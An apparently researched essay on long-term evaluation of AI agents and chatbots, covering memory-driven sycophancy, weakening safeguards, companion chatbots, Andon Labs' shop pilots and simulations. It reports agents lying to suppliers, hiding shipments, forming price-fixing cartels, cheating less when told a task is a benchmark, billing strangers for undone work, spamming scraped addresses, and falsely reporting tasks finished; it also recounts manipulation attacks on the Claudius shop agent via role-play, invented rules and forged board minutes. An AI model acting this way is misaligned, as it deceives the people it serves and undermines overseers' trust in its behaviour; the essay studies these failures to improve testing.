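People were in a slightly better mood after talking with a warm model than after talking with a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health or social health, two scores the researchers calculated from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so even a small average effect is unlikely.

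The topic mattered slightly more. After a month, people who had discussed emotional subjects had marginally worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because the emotional group was no different from people who had only one conversation, while the political group was a little better off. It would be surprising if a month of debating British policy with a chatbot improved emotional health, and since this comparison wasn't randomised, the two trials may have attracted different people.

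People clearly noticed when the model remembered earlier chats, but its memory made little difference to how much they liked it or how they felt. The trial didn't test whether memory made the advice worse.

### Stored conversations and flattery

Jain and colleagues did check this. They had 38 American students use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking had behaved badly in all ten. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

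Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile (a short summary of the student extracted from those conversations with another prompt). The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | With full conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
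| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models when tested on a blank chat, but with a memory profile it excused the user in roughly three-quarters of cases. Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after the researchers filled its context with unrelated conversations written by ChatGPT. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the models may have interpreted as a request to be nice.

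The study compared replies with and without two weeks of history but never compared the third day with the fourteenth, so it doesn't show that flattery grows day by day. The researchers expect longer histories to have a stronger effect. They could test this easily by cutting off each student's record after one, three and seven days and asking for the same advice.

The method is a good compromise between a pilot and a laboratory test. Real people spent two weeks producing the histories, but anyone with permission can now use them to test a new model in an hour.

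A newer study suggests why a summary can be worse than the full record. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) invented short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, stored them in three commercial memory systems, then asked the model a question on the same subject. They counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to the one implied by the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 6% of the time when it was given the whole conversation and 41% when it was given only the notes from a system called Mem0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were under 2% and 40%. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2 stayed below 4% with every system.

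The memory systems tended to save the user's claims and drop the assistant's replies. Suppose a user argues that it's fine to read a partner's messages, and the assistant objects. A week later, the notes may record only that the user thinks it's fine. With Mem0, the assistant's objection in the original conversation made almost no difference to sycophancy, but if the user had then admitted the mistake, sycophancy fell from 42% to 7%. Accurate notes had an equally strong effect in the other direction, often correcting a model that had been wrong. The simplest fixes that Bensal and colleagues tried were to save the assistant's replies as well and to store a summary of the whole exchange.

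GPT-5.1 was unaffected in one study and its successor was badly affected in the other, but the tests were very different. The students' histories were mostly about everyday matters such as coursework and recipes, whereas the invented conversations contained the exact mistake that the next question tested. The invented conversations are therefore better for finding the fault than for estimating how often it occurs.

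In *PersistBench* (2026), another set of tests, turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models examined, but about 30% of replies still failed. Shop agents like Claudius gave in to customers within a few messages, so sycophancy doesn't depend on a long memory.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

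The statement came out while a California couple were suing OpenAI. They say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

OpenAI gave no figures for how quickly the safeguards weaken, or after how many messages. A test that sends one alarming message to a fresh chat can't detect this failure. But OpenAI attributes it to the length of the exchange, and a person can write hundreds of messages in a weekend, so a laboratory can test for it by placing the alarming message at the end of a long conversation. It is harder to test what happens when somebody mentions suicide in one chat and opens a new one days later, a problem OpenAI said it was also working on.

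Newer models do better on OpenAI's own tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies about suicide from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI put the model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. The test conversations were chosen to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. Still, up to one failure in 20 is a lot when the user may be suicidal. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually.

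### The case for companions

Many people use chatbots for company to feel better, and there is good evidence that it works. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran a series of experiments with chatbots designed to be caring. In one, talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube. In another, people talked to a companion for seven days, and it kept reducing their loneliness throughout. Feeling heard seemed to matter most. Participants also underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

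Hermann, a marketing professor who wasn't involved, told Schoenberger that this was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt before and after using the chatbot. People could feel less lonely after each conversation and still be as lonely a month later as when they started.

Trials that looked for a lasting change have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks chatting daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another student they didn't know, or writing one sentence in a journal. Sam improved mood more than journaling did, but reduced loneliness no more. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human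 partners, so a lack of kind words can't explain the difference. Li, the lead author, suggests that people also need the chance to support someone else.

Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size could have missed a modest effect, but it provides some evidence against the assumption that companion chatbots are unusually addictive.

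None of this rules out a lasting benefit for people who have nobody else to talk to. Students have plenty of potential friends nearby, and Dunn, the UBC study's senior author, says that chatbot companions might be more valuable to isolated older people. A trial for them would need to compare the chatbot with regular phone calls from a volunteer as well as with no intervention, because they lack a caring person to talk to.

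### Longer use and rarer harms

Studies that follow people for a year report worse outcomes for users of companion chatbots, but none assigned people at random. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and resurveyed 439 of them about 12 months later. People who had stayed heavily involved with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, mostly because they also spent less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to chatbots afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't take the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

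Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over a year, which gave them a better chance of seeing whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. On a single question about emotional isolation, rising chatbot use predicted rising loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

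Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study in which Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika contained more signs of loneliness and depression than posts by comparison groups. In interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion during grief or a break-up, so it is hard to know how much of the distress the app caused.

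Four weeks may also be too short to show how attachment changes over time. It could fade, as it did with the home robot Vector. Or a small group could become steadily more dependent while everyone else gets bored, and the average would barely change.

Even a large trial is likely to miss rare crises. Suppose a chatbot triggers a severe mental health crisis in one user in 10,000 each month. A four-week trial with 2,028 people would have about an 18% chance of including at least one case, and nobody could tell from one case whether the chatbot was responsible. A service with 100 million users would have 10,000 such cases a month.

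To study heavy users, who matter most here, researchers could recruit people who already talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day and pay a randomly chosen half to stop for a month. This would test whether heavy use makes people lonelier without asking anyone to start. Stopping might distress people who have become attached, so the researchers would need to offer support and let anyone go back early.

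## Which failures needed weeks to appear

Most of the failures in these trials could have happened within hours or days. Claude could have misquoted the price of a tungsten cube on the shop's first morning, and Hobbit was bad at picking things up from the start. The failures that needed weeks to appear mostly came from drivers, doctors and chatbot users adjusting to a system that had hardly changed.

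The failures fall into four kinds by cause. Some are rare but as likely on the first day as on the hundredth. Some build up inside the system, for example when an agent's records outgrow its context window. Some build up in people, who stop checking, lose a skill or lose interest. The rest come from the surroundings, such as worn parts, staff routines or a power cut that affects every machine at once.

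The onset times in the table are rough estimates, and are often well before anyone noticed the failure.

| Cause | Example | Onset time | Cheapest test that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but constant | Hobbit left its charger for no apparent reason | Probably none | Leave several robots on their chargers for a few weeks |
| System: lost memory | Mona, the café manager, forgot orders it had already placed | Days | Fill the model's context with later messages, then mention gloves |
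| System: escalating language | Two shop agents spent the night on "eternal transcendence" | Hours | Let two agents talk overnight |
| People: inattention | Tesla drivers learned how long they could ignore a reminder | About a week, perhaps less | Several long sessions on a test track |
| People: dependence | A month with a warm chatbot made people want AI companionship more | More than one conversation, at most four weeks | A randomised trial with weekly questionnaires |
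| People: lost skill | Polish doctors found fewer growths on days without AI | Up to three months | Compare doctors' unaided results before and after, using hospital records |
| People: lost interest | Some British practices used their AI stethoscopes less and less | Probably months | Count monthly use in a few practices |
| Surroundings: maintenance | Roomba owners reported more technical problems | Two to six months | Run the robots all day in a dusty room |
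| Surroundings: staff routines | Kenyan clinicians wrote up visits too late for the AI's advice to help | None | Watch clinicians for a day |
| Surroundings: shared outage | Waymo's cars overwhelmed its remote staff in a blackout | None, but it takes hundreds of cars | Send the staff hundreds of fake requests at once |

Five of these failures may have needed a week or more to appear. Four of them occurred in people, and the fifth was the Roombas' technical problems, which a laboratory could bring out sooner by running the robots all day.

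People's adjustment to a system is harder to speed up. Some of it may depend on hours of use rather than days elapsed, as the heavy users of Pilot Assist in the Volvo trials suggest, and longer sessions would then make it happen sooner. But a doctor's habits form over many real patients, and attachment to a chatbot probably depends on what else happens in the user's life that month.

The tests in the last column rely on hindsight. Without it, a developer might have to run hundreds of such tests, most of which would find nothing. A developer can use one pilot to check for all of these failures at once, though not very efficiently.

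Some failures have more than one cause. Luna neglected the attendance policy at Andon Market partly because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory, but nobody would have noticed if an employee hadn't kept arriving late. Replacing one part at a time can help find the cause. If a month-old agent recovers when given empty notes, the failure had built up inside the agent, whereas experienced users who stay inattentive with a new copy of the system have themselves changed. Few of these trials made such swaps, although the Norwegian colonoscopy trial came close by removing the AI after introducing it.

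### Failures that wait for a trigger

A failure can also take weeks to appear just because the situation that triggers it is rare:

P(failure on a given day) = P(trigger) × P(failure if triggered)

Suppose customers ask a shop agent for an unfamiliar product on 2% of days, and the agent quotes a price below cost half of those times. The failure then happens on 1% of days, so a pilot needs about 300 unit-days for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the earlier detection formula. A tester who asks for unfamiliar products has a 97% chance of seeing it within five attempts.

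A laboratory has a large advantage once somebody knows what triggers a failure, and a pilot can reveal those triggers. Andon Labs drew on its real vending machines when it rewrote its simulation, adding suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries, trusted suppliers who go out of business, and unhappy customers who demand refunds.

### Separating length from realism

Live-in pilots are both longer and more realistic than ordinary tests, and comparing four kinds of test helps to separate the two.

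*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a short simulation that put AI models in charge of a robot in a virtual home and gave them one task at a time, such as responding to a smoke alarm. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' rewritten vending simulation, is a long simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) is a short real-world test in which three models ran 15 businesses for 77 hours. Andon Market and Andon Café are live-in pilots.

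| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | HomeLoop: robots that act before finding out why an alarm went off | Vending-Bench 2: whether an agent can run a business for a year, and how it treats suppliers |
| **Real** | MMM-Bench: whether strangers will pay, and what agents do with real sign-up forms | Andon Market and Café: rules neglected for months, and staff who adapt to their manager |

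The comparison is rough, since HomeLoop tests a different job and the tests mostly used different models.

### A simulated year

Vending-Bench 2 starts the agent with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In September 2026 the leaderboard listed 63 models. At five runs each, that is up to 315 simulated years. One year cost $104 in model fees with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

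In the original simulation, Backlund and Petersson found that every model had runs that went off course. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. This is the best evidence that agents have become less likely to collapse over a long job, and neither a 77-hour test nor one shop could have provided it. Better tools for notes and reminders probably helped too. Rare collapses could still go unseen, because one that happens in 1 run in 20 has only a 23% chance of appearing in five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its figures from the same leaderboard, so it doesn't provide a second measurement.

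The simulation also exposed dishonest bargaining. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

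The lies could develop within days. In another run, Opus 5.5 invented a competing quote on the sixth day, and the new supplier matched it. But Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which could make one bad decision last for months. Researchers could easily test how much such notes matter by deleting the policy halfway through some simulated runs.

### Seventy-seven hours of real business

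MMM-Bench began on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business also had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents chose what to sell, but they had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They could not contact strangers to find customers.

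| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130, $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Astra ranked first because it sold nothing, having concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to a post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

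With five businesses per model, the ranking is fragile. A single business, which sold funeral programmes, caused half of Claude's losses, and the $54 gap between Claude and Gemini is small compared with the spread in results among Claude's businesses.

The losses are also only weak evidence that the agents are bad at business. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks on its adverts into purchases, compared with about 4% for typical human-run businesses. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11. If those customers had paid the same average price, Claude's total loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70, before any extra delivery costs. A person with the same products and adverts might also have lost money over 77 hours.

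Claude Fable 5.2 also took the simulated test and finished the year with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). That is a gain of about $25 a day, or only $80 in 77 hours at an even pace, so losing money over three days in the real world doesn't show that the simulation was too easy. A fairer comparison would use its simulated balance on the fourth day, which Andon Labs could look up in its logs.

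MMM-Bench was more informative about obstacles that simulations usually leave out. Astra would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked people for help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, whereas Claude refused to enter a false one. These problems appeared within three days, so the test exposed them because it was realistic, not because it was long. Now that they are known, a simulation could include the same forms.

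The rules of a short real-world test strongly affect what it finds. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 sent mass emails to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a web forum. MMM-Bench banned unsolicited contact, so it can't show whether the newer models it tested would send such bills or emails if allowed to.

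Agents were inactive in both tests. Almost all of Bottleneck's agents spent most of their time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Only a longer trial could show whether such agents eventually start working or stay idle for months.

Three days is also too short for an agent to forget much of its own history, as Mona did at Andon Café. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the café's odd purchases on that forgetting (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

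### What simulations do better

No real shop in these trials had a rival AI shop nearby, so a single live-in pilot would never have shown how an agent treats AI competitors, however long it lasted. Vending-Bench Arena tests this by having several agents run vending machines at the same location, where they can compete or trade. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. Petersson told Sources that Claude's Mythos model had gone further, making a competitor depend on it for wholesale goods so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

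Simulations are also quick to repeat when a new model comes out. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The GPT models got worse on honesty, since GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and GPT-6 Astra never had. A year-long pilot of Opus 5 might well have ended after Opus 5.5 replaced it, and its results on collusion would have been out of date.

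For home robots, the main advantage of simulation is variety. Hobbit's team needed years of work to test it in 18 homes, whereas ElMallah and colleagues generated 2,100 home layouts from the plans of real Swiss flats. Simulations can also include emergencies that nobody would stage in an occupied home. In one group of tasks, the same smoke alarm may be caused by a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, ordinary cooking or a faulty sensor. The robot has 170 seconds before the hot pan ignites, so going to look first uses up time it may need to prevent a fire.

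The best of six models scored 61.9% across HomeLoop's 20 tasks. Models did something they shouldn't have more than twice as often as they failed to act. They often switched off the stove before checking why the alarm had sounded. A pilot might take years to show this, since kitchen fires are rare, and by then someone might have been hurt.

Simulated homes leave out difficulties too. Hobbit's team turned down awkward homes, and ElMallah and colleagues similarly dropped about 600 of 3,400 floor plans, some because of problems such as a blocked doorway. They ran their main experiments in one hand-built house and tried one model in ten others, so they have yet to use most of the variety they created. HomeLoop also leaves out low-level control of the robot's body, so a robot could do well in it and still be as bad as Hobbit at gripping a glasses case.

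Many simulations are also unrealistic because they pause while a model computes its next action. ElMallah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simulated fire or flood kept spreading during that time. GPT-4 had been the strongest agent when the simulation paused, but without the pause it did worse on average than a simple set of rules.

Pilots have weaknesses that running them longer doesn't fix. Most have few sites, and many lack a control group. Operators also repair failures before they can do damage. Petersson told Fortune that after six months Anthropic's office shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he didn't think people could do much better. But no person ran a similar shop for comparison, and the staff help described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) may partly explain why the shop ran so smoothly.

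Repairs are especially likely to hide slow failures. If staff clear out an agent's muddled notes every Monday, a 28-day trial is in effect four seven-day trials, and a failure that develops only after two weeks of accumulated notes can't occur. Gao and colleagues list a robot's dependence on human help among the main things to measure, but warn that withholding necessary help can be unsafe. Operators should therefore keep making repairs and record each one, along with how long the system had run since the previous repair.

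### Models that recognise a test

Laboratory tests have become harder to interpret because newer models often recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5.2 identified its environment as a simulation and recalled details from the original paper, such as each product having a set price sensitivity. It treated a supplier going out of business as a possible trap and customer complaints as test questions.

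It was partly right, since Andon Labs had published a description of these mishaps. But its suspicion seems to have made it cautious in running the shop. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It came 12th, far behind Gemini 4 Carbon at $16,484. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution.

Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

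This experiment took only a couple of days, and the added sentence may have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Still, Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed coding task that nobody had designed as a trap. A low cheating rate on obvious traps may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic looked for the same problem in its models using tools that read their internal activity. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Fable 5.2 is an example of why the direction matters, because awareness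 seems to have lowered its score as a shopkeeper but made it look more honest on the traps.

The Arena results are uncertain for the same reason. An agent that thinks its rivals are fictional may see no harm in fixing prices with them, or it may behave well because it expects someone to grade it. Running the same games with and without a sentence saying that they are a test would give a first indication of whether these beliefs affect what the agent does.

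A live-in pilot makes a model less likely to think it is being tested, but doesn't rule it out. Andon Market's screen listed Fable 5.2 as the shop's model in December, and a model that has read about Andon Labs could easily mistake a real shop for another of the company's tests. If it then treats a real complaint as a test question, the customer loses out.

### Replaying real use

Tests built from records of real use fall between laboratory evaluations and live deployments. For its production evaluations, OpenAI removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write a reply to replace the original. The user's messages are real, so they give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested. Jain and colleagues' study of sycophancy used students' stored conversations in a similar way.

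Replays are very good at finding rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 10,000, a replay of 100,000 conversations will almost certainly produce at least one, and no user will receive it. Replays can also reveal failures that build up in a system's memory, as long as the records include what the system had stored about the user.

Replays of recorded conversations are less useful for studying changes in people. A replay can show what a new model would write to someone who has used a chatbot every day for a month, but not whether that person would then ring a friend or keep chatting. The person was also responding to the old model, and might have asked a new one different questions. Developers could partly make up for this if they grouped the conversations by how long each person had been using the chatbot, then compared the replies to new and long-standing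 users.

For an agent that acts, a replay also goes out of date as soon as the agent departs from the recorded decisions. Suppose the old café manager ordered 3,000 gloves on Monday and the new agent orders none. By Thursday, the recorded messages describe a delivery it never requested. Evaluators can restart the replay from the real records at each decision, which tests single purchases well but hides how one mistake leads to another. To see that, they have to simulate the rest of the week or let the agent run the café.

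## Participants who play with or attack the system

The results of a live-in pilot depend on whether participants use the system as ordinary customers would, treat it as a game, or try to break it. In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs deliberately gave their shop agent, Claudius, to people who would try to break it.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the trial, which the paper's journalist Joanna Stern hosted for three weeks. The shop was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touchscreen for payment. Claudius started with $1,000, took requests over Slack and set the prices. Stern stocked the shelves and, in the first version, had to approve every purchase.

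That version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first phase of Project Vend. It was strict while only a few people could message it. It refused requests for cigarettes and underwear, and wrote that it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions".

Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages telling Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced that everything would be free for two hours. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that a company rule, which he had invented, required it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. The headline puts the loss at hundreds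 of dollars, perhaps because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic brought in the second version, with the newer Sonnet 4.5 and a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while the two agents refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long posted a forged company document and forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, and Seymour Cash asked for confirmation from a colleague it could trust. After more discussion, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again.

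Claudius had therefore spotted the forgery. It would have scored full marks on a test that only measured whether the model could recognise a fake document, but the agents didn't stick to their correct judgement.

Anthropic and Andon Labs think Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window filled up. That is plausible, but the window was full of messages from journalists who had been arguing with the agent for hours, and it may have given in because of their persistence. Andon Labs could test the two explanations by filling one copy's context with ordinary snack orders, leaving another's nearly empty, and showing both the same forged minutes.

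The newsroom trial is also a poor comparison of the two versions. The journalists had a week's practice before they met the second one, so it faced more skilled opponents. Giving each version to half of the newsroom at the same time would have been fairer. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, also told Stern that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the Claude that customers get.

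### What the newsroom test measured

The test measured what determined people can achieve, but it provides very little evidence of how often ordinary customers would try. Few office workers would write 140 messages to get free crisps, especially when the cabinet had no lock and anyone could have taken a packet. The journalists were trying to win, and their story would be more entertaining if the shop went bankrupt.

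Even the main safeguard depended on someone who was taking part in the game. Stern had to approve purchases in the first version, so she presumably approved the PlayStation. An owner spending their own money would probably have refused.

The agent still set its prices to zero because someone outside the business told it to, and one example is enough to prove that this can happen. But the incident needs to be read as a test result, and public records don't always make that easy. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the shops under *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). Its AI-written summary doesn't separate invited testers from ordinary customers. Anyone who used such lists to estimate how often shop agents lose money would count a successful red-teaming exercise as an accident.

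Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) are much clearer about this distinction in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six AI agents on isolated virtual machines, four running on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and lasting memory, and could run commands on their machines. Twenty AI researchers volunteered to spend two weeks using the agents, testing them and trying to break them.

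The volunteers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, and reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The paper also describes failed attempts, in which an agent refused or recognized a trick.

Shapira and colleagues say they were trying to establish that serious weaknesses exist, not to estimate failure rates. One concrete case is enough to establish a weakness, whereas showing that a system is robust takes a lot of evidence. Dividing ten breaches by twenty researchers would give a meaningless 50%, since the researchers chose whatever they thought might work and tried it as often as they liked. The results can't be used to rank the two models either, because people attacked them in different ways. The study lasted as long as some live-in pilots, but it was a red-teaming exercise, because the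 participants mostly had no use for the agents apart from testing them.

### The case for hostile customers

Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that people usually tried to fool each of its deployments several times a day. It considers these attempts an effective way to crowdsource safety testing, but accepts that they may make the deployments less realistic.

The strongest evidence for that view is the range of things people tried. Petersson told Latent Space that during the vote on a name for the chief executive, one Anthropic employee convinced Claudius that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which gained it 164,000 votes. An ordinary customer has no reason to do this, but it exposed a fault in Claudius, which accepted one person's word for what thousands of others wanted. A dishonest customer could use the same fault to get a group discount.

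Playful users can also give early warning of a more serious attack. Andon Labs' August report mentions an agent that created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Three months later, Long defeated Seymour Cash with minutes from an imaginary board. If someone had checked after the first incident what the agents would do on a board's orders, they could have found the weakness before the newsroom did.

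Moving the shop to a more ordinary location isn't simple either. The founders told Latent Space that they ruled out a public place for the first machine because people would probably have vandalised it. An office avoided that problem, but its customers were not typical.

Besides making the numbers unrealistic, hostile customers could lead a model to suspect that it is being tested. Andon Labs says it may move to friendlier settings if models become aware of how unusual their situation is. Since then, Claude Fable 5.2 has recognised Andon Labs' simulation as a test and run its shop more timidly as a result. A stream of messages about Soviet vending machines strongly suggests a test, so attackers could make a newer model as suspicious of a real shop as of a simulated one.

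The most useful kind of participant also depends on the model. The newsroom's agents were too generous, so greedy customers exposed that flaw. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 won a simulated competition partly by breaking 11 agreements with its rivals. To find that fault in a real shop, a trial would need people who trust the agent and keep their side of a deal. Participants who were all trying to trick the agent might never notice it.

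### When the attackers get bored

Attackers eventually stop. The office shop's results improved during the same months that Anthropic's staff tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from customers haggling less.

If employees try to get a discount 100 times in one month and succeed 50 times, then try 20 times a few months later and succeed 10 times, discounts have fallen by 80% but the agent is as easy to persuade as before. Researchers need to count attempts as well as successes to tell whether the agent has improved or employees have lost interest. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published the number of attempts.

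Boredom probably doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic says that employees had largely moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. It also says that Claudius became much better at finding goods, pricing them and completing sales for people who dealt with it in good faith, but remained an easy target for hostile testers. A single profit figure doesn't separate these two findings.

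### Reporting the two groups separately

Reweighting can sometimes turn a result from hostile testers into an estimate for ordinary customers. Suppose 40% of the people in a trial attack the agent and 30% of the attackers succeed. Then 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of all users succeed. If only 1% of the customers in an ordinary shop would attack the same agent, and they are equally skilled, the figure is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%, one-fortieth of the rate in the trial.

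This leaves out failures that happen without an attack, such as a wrong price quoted to someone who just wants a drink. A fuller formula is

failure rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the share of users who attack, s is the share of attackers who succeed, and f is the share of other users who experience a failure. The table applies the formula to an invented trial with 200 users, in which none of the other users experienced a failure.

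| | Attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the trial | 80 | 120 |
| Users with a failure | 24 | 0 |
| Failure rate (95% confidence interval) | 30% (21–41%) | 0% (0–2.5%) |
| Contribution to the overall rate if 1% attack | 0.2–0.4% | 0–2.5% |

The upper limit of 2.5% comes from the rule of three (3/120). Although the ordinary users had no failures, they account for most of the uncertainty about how often the agent would fail in an ordinary shop. Recruiting another 500 ordinary customers would reduce that uncertainty a lot, while another 80 attackers would barely help.

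It is hard to decide who counts as an attacker. The same journalist might buy a drink and later forge a memo, so it may be better to classify conversations than people. The success rate of attacks also depends on whether attempts or messages are counted. Long's Soviet story was one success in one attempt, or one success in 140 messages. A trial could avoid some of these problems by assigning roles at random and telling half of the participants to shop normally, but those people would no longer be using the shop entirely for their own purposes.

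The 1% is also a guess, and the share of attackers may grow. An agent that is easy to fool attracts more of them, because someone who discovers that a shop gives away PlayStations will tell their friends. A developer should therefore recalculate the estimate with several values of a. At 10% attackers, the attacks alone would produce a rate of 3%.

### One success that affects everyone

Reweighting assumes that each person's result depends only on what that person does. Barry's message broke that assumption, because it set the price to zero for the whole newsroom. Statisticians call this interference between participants.

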